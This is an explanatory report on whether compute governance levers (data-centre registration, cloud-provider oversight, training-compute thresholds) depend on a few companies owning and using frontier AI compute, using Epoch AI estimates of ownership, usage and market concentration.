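# Does compute governance depend on a few operators controlling frontier AI compute?

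## What compute governance is and what it assumes about who holds the compute

Compute governance is the use of rules about computing power to see, shape or limit what AI developers do. "Compute" means the computing power used to develop and run AI, which comes from specialized chips in data centers. Governments already do this. The United States restricts exports of the most powerful AI chips, the European Union places extra requirements on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and the US and British governments have funded shared machines for researchers who cannot afford their own.

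Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) set out the general case for compute governance in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The other inputs to an AI system, data and algorithms, are information, as is the trained model, so people can copy them at almost no cost. A chip is a physical object, and nobody else can use it while one customer is using it.

How long compute governance will remain useful to governments is disputed. Some argue that rules on compute work mainly because a handful of companies control most of it. If so, the market for compute (who buys, owns and rents it) is what matters, and a new kind of chip is important only to the extent that it changes that market. This argument is hard to assess when stated so loosely, and making it more exact requires defining some terms.

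### Training and inference

Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. In training, a model learns from data, and a single large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Each answer takes very little compute, but models produce so many that the total can be large. Google reported that inference accounted for 60 percent of its machine-learning energy use from 2019 to 2021. Training runs are usually measured in total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations they took.

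Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling about every six months, while the amount of computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. At that slower pace, thirteen years of better chips would account for a factor of less than a hundred. Most of the rest came from developers spending more money to buy or rent far more chips.

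"Frontier compute" means the compute available to the developers of the most capable models, for research and inference as well as training. The research group Epoch AI measures different chips in a common unit, the H100-equivalent, by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100-equivalents. These figures are based on specification sheets, so they only roughly indicate how a chip performs in practice.

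### From chip design to developer

The supply chain begins with chip vendors such as Nvidia and AMD, which design and sell AI chips but don't manufacture them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. The processors are then packaged with high-speed memory. An operator, meaning a company that runs large AI data centers, installs the chips with power, cooling and fast networking. It may use them itself or rent them out as a cloud service. The frontier developer, at the end of the chain, trains the most capable models on compute it owns or rents. Some companies fill several of these roles. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centers, rents out compute and trains its own models.

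Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index to measure how concentrated each stage is. The index is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, four equal companies score 2,500, and US competition agencies consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

| Stage | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | 86% (one company) | not reported |
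| Advanced lithography machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (one of three companies) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three together) | 1,410 |
| Use of frontier models | 19% (one company) | about 1,150 |

By this count, all the severe chokepoints (stages of supply held by so few companies that acting on them affects everyone downstream) are in chip production, not among the operators. But the cloud figure, which Akimitsu labels a proxy, is a poor measure of AI compute. It counts revenue from cloud services of every kind and leaves out companies such as Meta that own huge numbers of AI chips but have no cloud business. The figure for models comes from a single platform that routes requests among providers, so it misses most people who use a chatbot directly. Counts of AI chips show more concentration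 among operators. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the "hyperscalers") owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

### What makes compute governable

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that set compute apart from the other ingredients of AI.

Large-scale AI compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and a large data center can cost billions of dollars and needs building permits and a grid connection. By one estimate, there were only about 140 data centers in the 100-megawatt class in 2023. A satellite photograph can show the building but not what the computers inside are doing. To learn that, a regulator needs the operator's records.

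Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever possesses a chip can stop others from using it, for example by unplugging the network cable. Ideas can't be withheld this way. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, whereas nobody has a good way to count talent. Its supply chain is concentrated, and in the authors' view this concentration strengthens the other three properties.

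Two of these properties, excludability and quantifiability, would still hold for each chip if compute were spread among a million small owners, but no one would be in a position to exclude users or count chips at a tolerable cost. The fourth property mostly concerns the companies that make chips, though the paper also mentions cloud providers in describing it. The paper discusses the hosts of compute separately, where it says that regulators could reach a significant part of frontier AI because it sits in a relatively small number of data centers. So the number of chip producers and the number of hosts both matter in the paper's account, and one need not change with the other.

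### Four levers

A lever is a point where a rule can act.

The facility lever applies to data centers. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump has since revoked, told companies to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters. A cluster met the threshold if it was inside a single data center, had fast networking, and could perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

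Cloud-based governance works through the companies that supply compute. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that these companies protect models from theft, keep records of use, verify who their customers are and what they run, and cut off those who break the rules. The proposal also covers companies that supply compute only to themselves, so that a developer cannot avoid the rules by using its own compute.

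The model lever applies to trained models whose training compute exceeds a threshold. The EU's AI Act sets that threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and the 2023 US executive order set it at 10²⁶. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) counted three or four models above the EU threshold.

The chip-supply lever acts on the sale and shipment of chips. The newest example is the US Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, 2026. It requires a license to send advanced AI chips to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the site will supply significant compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. An operator that takes on such a customer after buying the chips also needs a license, so this export control partly regulates cloud services.

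### Makers, owners, users and sites

When people call AI compute "concentrated," they may mean that a few companies make the chips, that a few own them, that a few use them, or that the chips are in a few places. Any of these can change without the others changing.

Chip design and compute ownership can each become less concentrated without the other. Amazon and Google now design their own AI chips, so Nvidia could lose half its market while the same companies still owned the data centers. Nvidia could also keep its whole market while selling to hundreds of new buyers, which would spread out ownership but leave chip design as concentrated as before.

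Owners and users differ because so much compute is rented. Epoch AI credits a rented chip to the cloud company that controls it, so by its count OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, though the leading ones may take a much larger share within a few years. Use would then become more concentrated with no change in ownership. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes Epoch AI's separate estimates of compute use, which cover five frontier developers.

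One company can split a training run among several data centers, which gives an inspector more buildings to visit even though only one company is involved. The new US export rule accounts for this by adding up compute across "linked data centers" that work as a unified whole, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). Heim and colleagues likewise write their proposals for the legal entity that owns and operates the data centers, regardless of the number of buildings.

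### The argument in premises

The argument about market structure can now be put more exactly.

1. Few operators control frontier compute.
2. The facility, cloud and model levers work mainly because those operators are few.
3. What keeps the operators few does not depend on the hardware type, that is, on whether the chips are GPUs, special-purpose chips or something more exotic.
4. Therefore market structure, and not the chip, decides whether the levers last.

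Premise 2 omits the chip-supply lever because that lever depends on only a few companies designing and making chips, and a new type of hardware could change that.

Belfield (2025) comes closest to this argument in print, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Belfield writes that international governance can focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies because frontier AI needs huge, visible and expensive infrastructure. Belfield does not list a new kind of chip among the things that would undercut this, which are a failure of scaling (the tendency of models to improve as developers spend more compute on them), trouble concentrating enough electricity, large algorithmic improvements, and advances in distributed training.

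Sastry and colleagues think compute governance works better when a given capability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data center. They count cheaper and more specialized chips among the trends eroding these conditions. But they argue that while cheaper compute lets more people reach a fixed level of capability, the most capable models will probably still come from a small number of actors as long as scaling keeps improving models. This is a reason to believe premise 1, but only while that condition holds. Cheaper compute also limits what the levers can do, since a model that was at the frontier a few years ago may be dangerous and cheap to train. Neither work defends premise 3.

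So what would show each step to be wrong?

Premise 1 is false if someone outside the handful of operators could assemble a frontier training run without renting from any of them. Candidates include the smaller AI-focused cloud companies, of which Epoch AI counts at least dozens, and the government-backed projects outside the United States that made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Another possibility is decentralized training, in which many independent owners train one model together over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) expects new methods to let more actors do advanced training, but the hyperscalers to stay ahead because they can adopt the same methods and still have more chips. The premise also depends on what "control" means. If the company that decides what to run on rented chips is the one that controls them, the relevant count is of frontier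 developers. There are few of those too, but they are partly different companies, and a rule addressed to the chips' owners reaches them only indirectly.

Premise 2 is false if the levers would work about as well with many operators, which is a serious possibility. Data centers are easy to detect because they are large, and five hundred companies with one enormous building each would not be hard to find. Governments also enlist private companies to enforce rules without requiring that there be only a few of them. Heim and colleagues compare cloud providers to financial institutions that check customers for money laundering, and there are thousands of banks. Having few operators surely helps, but the premise says "mainly", so it depends on how much of a lever's effect would disappear if the number of operators rose from five to five hundred while the sites stayed large.

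Premise 3 is false if the large operators' position depends on a feature specific to today's chips. That feature could be ultra-fast memory, which, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips and makes them too expensive for most buyers. A chip that didn't need this memory would lower the cost of entry. But if the operators' advantage comes from cheap capital, electricity contracts and a large customer base, it would survive a change of chip.

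Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion could be false. A new hardware type might leave the same five companies in charge and still break a lever by making the measurement behind the rule unreliable. *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026) makes this point about neuromorphic chips, whose design imitates the brain. Unlike a GPU, which calculates in step with a clock, a neuromorphic chip computes only when a signal arrives. The number of operations is therefore a poor guide to what the system can do, and a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would lose much of its meaning. Work on chip-level controls has largely left such cases aside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), for example, does not systematically cover neuromorphic, quantum or optical computing. The premises therefore support a narrower claim than line 4: a new chip would not undo the levers *by multiplying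 the operators*. It could still undermine the units in which the rules are written, although a regulator would probably find it easier to agree on new ones with five companies than with five hundred.

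## Who owns frontier compute and who uses it

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so testing premise 1, that few operators control frontier compute, requires estimates. Epoch AI has estimated who owns the world's AI chips and how much compute five frontier developers use.

### Owners

Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. An earlier version of the estimate also showed a rise, from about 60 percent to about two-thirds, so the level is uncertain by a few points. The series stops at the end of 2025 because the figures for the first quarter of 2026 were not yet final.

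To get these numbers, Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each vendor sold, mostly from the vendors' reported revenue and estimates of average prices. It then divides the chips among buyers. This is easy for the chips that Google and Amazon design, since the two companies kept them all through 2025. Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the total, are harder to divide. Nvidia doesn't disclose how much each customer buys, but it tells investors what share of its data center revenue comes from the largest ones, usually about half. Epoch AI splits that share among the hyperscalers using analysts' estimates and checks the result against each company's capital spending. For example, the check led Epoch AI to raise Meta's share of Nvidia's data center products to about 13 percent for 2025, from the 11 percent that analysts estimated for 2024. At 11 percent, the portion of Meta's capital spending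 that went to Nvidia would have fallen in a year when Meta was spending heavily on AI.

By this method, the hyperscalers own about 60 percent of Nvidia compute and, counting the chips they design themselves, 71 percent of all AI compute. Google alone has about a quarter of the world's AI compute, roughly 5 million H100-equivalents. The largest owner outside the five is probably CoreWeave, a "neocloud" (a cloud company that rents out AI chips and does little else), with about 852,000. SpaceX, which took over the developer xAI in 2026, had about 550,000. There is no full breakdown of the rest.

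The ownership data leaves out smuggling. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025. Epoch assumes these chips came out of smaller buyers' orders, in which case they would not change the hyperscalers' share. Timing is a bigger problem, because the data counts a chip once the vendor books the sale, which can be months before the chip is running. The data also assigns each chip to one company even where several have a stake in it. For example, outside investors own part of SpaceX's Colossus 2 data center, but the data attributes all of it to SpaceX.

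Published figures imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of roughly 1,200 to 1,500 for compute ownership. Google's 25 percent share contributes 625 points, and Meta's 2.3 million of about 20 million H100-equivalents add around 130. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together hold about 35 percent, and the range reflects the different ways that share could be divided among them, assuming none owns more than Google. Seven or eight companies of equal size would score about the same. The index is below the 1,800-point threshold for a highly concentrated market, and far below the scores for lithography or packaging.

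### Users

Epoch AI estimates each developer's frontier compute in December 2025 as follows, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Median | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% |
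| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. Vendors had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, so the five developers were using 31 percent of everything sold. But not everything sold was running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes that chips take about one quarter to install, which leaves 16 million in operation and raises the five developers' share to 38 percent. If installation took two quarters, only 12 million would have been running and the share would be about half. (That is probably too high, since a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta.)

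The low ends of the five estimates add up to 4.3 million and the high ends to 8.8 million, or 27 to 55 percent of 16 million, though all five are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. The remaining compute, probably more than half, likely goes to systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see, smaller developers' language models, and models for images, biology or robotics.

If the five developers were the whole market, the index would be about 2,200, the same as for a market split equally among about 4.5 companies. This is over the 1,800 line, but five companies can't score below 2,000 however evenly they split a market, so the result mostly reflects the decision to look at five. The score is close to that minimum, which means no one developer is far ahead. If the market is all the compute in operation, the same five companies contribute only about 325 points to the index.

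Some of these estimates are much better than others, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows. OpenAI disclosed that its data centers had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, which can be converted fairly directly to a number of chips. Its reported spending on cloud services gives nearly the same estimate, 1.64 million H100-equivalents.

The main evidence for Anthropic's capacity is a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which gives a figure of 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on compute that year. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year might explain the gap. SpaceXAI's capacity is easier to estimate because SpaceX has said a good deal about its two data centers near Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2. The documentation's figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000, is slightly higher than the table's.

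It is hard to tell how much of Google's and Meta's compute goes to their AI labs. Of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents, about 3.4 million were probably running. Google's chief financial officer has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind uses about a third of the cloud half, mostly to serve Gemini models to businesses, and somewhat more than half of the rest. That makes 46 percent overall, but anything from a third to two-thirds is plausible. For Meta, Epoch AI assumes that about half goes to recommender systems and half to the AI lab, an estimate it calls "vibe-sy".

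Google therefore owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but Google DeepMind may still have had less available than OpenAI.

### Landlords and tenants

In the simple case, the owner of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent decides who gets them, and the two companies decide what to run on them. But Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, using up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet. Epoch AI leaves that compute out of OpenAI's total because OpenAI can't move it to research. For Anthropic, Epoch AI includes the compute that cloud companies use to run similar services with Anthropic's models, because Anthropic pays for it. Choices like these may change the estimates by 10 to 25 percent.

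SpaceX has its own AI lab but has agreed to rent compute to two of that lab's competitors, Anthropic and Google. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), the price is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Google, which already owns more compute than anyone else, will rent 110,000 GPUs for $920 million a month from October 2026. SpaceX has also signed a smaller deal with the startup Reflection AI. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, with some 1.1 million left for its own lab before the Google deal began.

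SpaceX still owns the chips in Colossus 1, so ownership data doesn't show that Anthropic is now, on paper, their user. Anthropic could lose these 280,000 H100-equivalents at three months' notice, so its access is less secure than it would be under a five-year contract, which industry analysts describe as typical.

Some arrangements involve several companies. Meta has signed contracts to rent compute from Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and sublets it to its own customers. At the Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own at least part of the site, Oracle reportedly buys all the compute, and OpenAI uses it.

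Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a still more complicated case. AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this transaction, is borrowing up to $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Separate project companies, with sponsors such as TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, have borrowed another $15.2 billion to build five data centers for Anthropic. The cloud company Fluidstack leases the buildings from them, and Anthropic leases from Fluidstack. One gigawatt can power about 600,000 of the newest TPUs, or 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than all the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025.

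Frontier compute now has half a dozen new legal owners, but they have much less say over the compute they own than Anthropic, Google and Broadcom do. AI XPV Platform exists to hold the chips and collect the rent. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the equipment, and Broadcom also covers most of the lenders' losses. Google has promised to support Fluidstack's rent, and at the Lake Mariner site it can take over the lease itself.

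### How few?

The answer depends on what is being counted.

| Who is counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers, as owners | 5 | 71% of compute sold |
| Hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX, as owners | 7 | about 78% of compute sold |
| Frontier developers, as users | 5 | about 38% of compute running |
| The two largest users, OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2 | about 21% of compute running |

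At the end of 2025, seven companies (the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX) owned nearly all the compute that the five frontier developers were using. If "few operators" means these seven, premise 1 is true for frontier compute in the strict sense, and the evidence for it is stronger than the 78 percent figure suggests. If it means only the five hyperscalers, the premise is false, because SpaceXAI is a frontier developer that works mainly in SpaceX's own data centers.

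The claim that a few companies control frontier compute is weaker when applied to who *could* train a frontier model. The owners outside the seven hold about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, which is more than any single developer uses. Those chips are scattered among many companies, but a few have enough for a large training run. Tesla said it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025, while the largest training run that Meta disclosed that year used 32,000 H100s. But a frontier developer needs far more compute than one run takes, and fewer companies own that much. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs, and OpenAI also needed compute to serve its products.

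Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The gap disappears when sites are counted instead of chips. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, surveyed six large cloud providers in October 2023 to see which governments could enforce their rules on compute inside their borders. They found 101 "cloud regions" (clusters of linked data centers) that offered GPUs, spread over 30 countries, with 27 in China and 22 in the United States. Only nine regions offered the H100, then the most powerful chip for training, and eight of those were American, so the US government was nearly the only one that could enforce its rules on advanced training on public clouds. The survey did not cover private clusters or Google's TPUs, and it could not determine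 how many chips each region had.

### Signs of spreading

The hyperscalers' share may have stopped rising. Nvidia said that in the quarter ending in January 2026 its five largest customers made up slightly over half of its data center revenue, and that other customers led its growth. For most of 2025, four of those five, all but Meta, had already accounted for about half. One quarter is weak evidence, and Nvidia's figures don't cover the hyperscalers' own chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, though some of these are probably for Anthropic.

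There are many neoclouds, but CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next fifteen in the United States and Europe combined. Its arrival has added a new owner of compute without much changing who uses it. Two customers brought in 65 percent of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI is almost certain that they were Microsoft and OpenAI.

State-backed projects look more independent. Nvidia says its sales in this category go mainly to customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Governments promote the projects, but companies, many of them local neoclouds, generally own them. The category makes up 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales, so even if all of it went to these five countries, each would get only about 3 percent on average.

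Chinese operators are the hardest to assess because Epoch AI groups them all together, so it is impossible to tell whether Chinese compute is more or less concentrated than American compute. Individual Chinese sites are small by American standards. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. But the developers of the best Chinese models may not need as much compute as American developers have. Epoch AI describes open-weight models such as DeepSeek's, which anyone can download and run, as not too far behind in quality. Chinese operators are a more serious exception to premise 1 than the neoclouds because they can serve Chinese developers without involving any of the seven companies.

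Frontier developers might also buy their own chips. In April 2026, Epoch AI expected Anthropic to own 10 to 20 percent of the TPUs made that year, based on Anthropic's $21 billion in orders with Broadcom. The AI XPV Platform deal suggests that developers may prefer long leases to buying, at least while their suppliers are willing to guarantee the debt.

### Signs of further concentration

Use is more likely than ownership to become concentrated in the next few years. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18 percent of the compute running at the end of 2025. In what Epoch AI calls a naïve illustration, the two start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share would grow by a third each year and exceed 80 percent of all AI compute after five years.

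Data from later in 2026 fits this fairly well. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing 4x per year and OpenAI's 3x. A dollar buys more compute each year, so the amount of compute is probably growing faster than spending. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6x in a year. At these rates, the two companies' share would rise from 18 percent to about 24 percent by the end of 2026, even with no gain from cheaper chips.

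Anthropic has also committed to compute spending years in advance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) describes a securities filing that lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute and related infrastructure. Half of that, $451.6 billion, is due by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year, compared with an annual rate of about $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

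The two companies' share can grow this way only while they can take compute from other users. After that, their compute can't grow faster than the world's total supply. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centers was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. Once the companies can no longer take compute from others, that spending would have to more than double every year for them to keep quadrupling their compute. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

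## How the facility, cloud and model levers depend on the number of operators

Premise 2 is that the facility, cloud and model levers work mainly because few companies operate frontier compute. One way to test this is to take the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that vendors had sold by the end of 2025 and imagine them divided equally among five companies, fifty or five thousand.

| Number of equal owners | H100-equivalents each | Clusters of 10²⁰ operations per second each could fill | Time each would need for 10²⁶ operations |
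|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,000,000 | 80 | under a day |
| 50 | 400,000 | 8 | 9 days |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | none | 2 years 4 months |

The third column uses the reporting threshold from the revoked Executive Order 14110. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so a cluster needs about 50,000 of them to reach that threshold.

The last column uses the training threshold in California's frontier AI law, which is 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues assume a 90-day run that achieves 34 percent of the chips' peak speed. At the H100's 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, each chip performs 2.6 × 10²¹ operations during the run, so reaching the threshold takes about 38,000 chips. Their figure is 60,000, which is too high for their own inputs. The column also assumes that all of an owner's chips could work on a single run, which would be very hard with four million chips.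 Real ownership would be less evenly divided, so some of the fifty or five thousand owners would be much bigger than the rest.

### Data centers

Under a facility rule, the owner of a large cluster first tells an agency where the cluster is and how much computing power it has. The agency enters it in a register, and inspectors can then visit, count the chips and ask for the operator's records. Building permits, grid connections and satellite images help the agency find unreported sites. Sastry and colleagues point out that an owner could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, though nobody has yet shown that this works for an AI supercomputer.

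Governments can require data centers to register even when they have many owners and aren't very large. The EU already makes data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment, about what 400 H100s would draw, report their energy use and data traffic. The register serves energy policy, so it doesn't record who is training what.

Sites are harder to find when their owners don't disclose them, especially if the sites are small. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, too little to stand out much from other commercial electricity use. A cluster of 50,000 H100s draws more than 60 megawatts, 400 times as much. Even at that scale, power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other computing, such as a climate simulation, and nobody has published an error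 rate for detecting training runs this way.

Few owners can make up for small sites. If one of five companies scattered its chips among thousands of small rooms, satellites would be useless, but the company would still have an inventory, and the regulator could demand it. Large sites can also make up for having many owners, since an agency can find enormous buildings whoever owns them. There is a limit to how many such buildings there can be: 20 million H100-equivalents fill at most 400 clusters of the size in the executive order. (The limit rises as vendors sell more chips, unless the threshold rises too.)

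The lever fails when there are many owners *and* their sites are small. If each of the five thousand owners kept its 4,000 chips on its own premises, each site would draw about 5 megawatts, which is below the threshold, so the register would be empty. The government could lower the threshold, but then it would have five thousand sites to inspect, and the unreported ones would be hard to tell from other data centers.

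The facility lever depends more on large sites than on few owners, provided the reporting rule applies to the building rather than to each owner. Thirteen owners with 4,000 H100-equivalents each could rent space in the same data center. Together they would have 52,000, enough to qualify, but if the rule counted each owner's cluster separately, none of them would have to report. If it counted everything in the building, the lever would work almost as well with fifty owners as with five, and would still work with five thousand if they shared large sites.

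The facility lever also depends on the hardware, but mostly for detecting clusters from outside. A new type of chip that did the same work with a tenth of the electricity would cut the 60-megawatt cluster to 6 megawatts. The owner could still report the cluster, but an agency would have a harder time finding it if it went unreported.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Under Heim and colleagues' scheme, cloud companies would secure models, keep records, and verify and enforce compliance on the government's behalf. Governments already use airlines this way, requiring them to check passengers' identities and deny some passengers boarding.

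Most of the necessary information is in records that cloud companies keep anyway. For billing, they record which chips a customer rented, for how many hours, and how the chips were connected. A customer can hardly falsify these billing records. For maintenance, the companies track power draw and network traffic. A company can use all these records to estimate how much compute a customer used and whether the work was training or inference. A large training run tends to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a steady rate, with regular traffic among them and little traffic to the internet.

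Researchers have trained software to recognize such patterns. One set of classifiers, trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs at an MIT computing center, distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that accuracy would probably be lower in a commercial cloud, where hardware and software vary more. They also think a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to the government. But few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier model, so a provider could investigate doubtful cases by hand.

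Providers can't do everything in the proposal today. They normally can't see a customer's code or data, so they can't check what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a required safety test. They can close an account, but they can't block one forbidden model. Their usual security is good enough against opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not against a hostile state. These limits depend little on the number of providers.

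#### Work split among several providers

The number of providers matters most when a customer uses more than one, because each company has records only for its own machines. A developer could train a model for a month at one provider, copy the half-trained model to another, and finish at a third. The developer wouldn't need decentralized training, because the stages happen one after another. If the whole run took 10²⁶ operations, split evenly, each provider would have a record of only about 3.3 × 10²⁵. This is similar to "structuring" in banking, where a customer breaks up a large transaction to stay under the reporting limit.

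Heim and colleagues suggest that providers also measure the rate at which a customer uses compute. A customer with 38,000 H100s is on course to reach 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, so the provider could report it in the first week. To stay unnoticed, the customer would have to rent smaller clusters and either train more slowly or train across several at once.

They also argue that splitting a training run is impractical because it would take more than ten providers. They reason that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much training compute as the last. If the threshold is just above what the current generation uses, a developer training the next generation must split the run into more than ten parts to keep each below the threshold. This holds for a run of ten times the threshold, but a run of twice the threshold needs only three providers.

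How easily a developer could find ten providers also depends on how many large operators there are. It would be impossible with five operators and easy with fifty that each had 400,000 H100-equivalents. The actual market is somewhere in between. Owners outside the largest seven hold 4.4 million H100-equivalents in total, enough for more than a hundred clusters of 38,000, but few of them have enough chips for even one.

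If compute were split equally among five thousand providers, even an honest developer would have to use several at once for a frontier run. A provider with 4,000 chips could perform only about 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, so checking each provider separately against a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss every frontier run.

An agency could solve part of this problem by collecting reports from all the providers and adding up each customer's use. It could easily add up even five thousand reports, but it could recognize that several customers with different names were the same developer only if every provider checked identities properly. Suppose each provider had a 1 percent chance of failing to do so. The chance of at least one failure would be 5 percent with five providers, 39 percent with fifty and almost 100 percent with five thousand. One failure wouldn't always be enough for an evader,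 since a small provider can't host a frontier run alone. But with five thousand providers, about fifty would fail, and an evader could combine their compute.

Financial regulators already face this problem. Some banks are careless, so regulators catch only some money laundering. A cloud scheme with thousands of providers would probably work about as well, which may be acceptable for record keeping but not for preventing a single dangerous training run.

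#### Developers that own their machines

Cloud oversight works best when the provider and the developer are separate companies, because a developer that owns the data center is checking itself. The proposed rules would still apply to such a company, but Heim and colleagues note that it would have a strong incentive to report falsely. They suggest direct inspections, whistleblower protections and perhaps licenses for the operators. They have similar worries about close partnerships, such as OpenAI's with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon, and mention antitrust law as a way to limit the partnerships that most encourage collusion.

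Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI belong to companies that own huge data centers, and they account for 52 percent of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to the five frontier developers. Independent cloud companies therefore supply only about half of that compute, even ignoring the partnerships.

The gap could also grow even if the number of owners barely changed. If OpenAI and Anthropic bought all their own chips, the seven large owners would become nine, which would be almost as easy to count and inspect. But no independent company would be left to check any of the five developers. The cloud lever therefore fits premise 2 better than the facility lever does, but it also requires the few operators to be independent of the developers, a condition the premise doesn't include.

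The scheme is still mostly a proposal in the United States. While it was in force, Executive Order 14110 directed cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs, but it didn't require the same for domestic customers. The export rule of November 2026 brings back part of the idea for certain foreign customers.

### Thresholds for models and developers

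A training threshold applies to the developer. The developer adds up the operations in a training run and, if the total exceeds the threshold, must notify a regulator and meet further requirements. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses systemic risk. Its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

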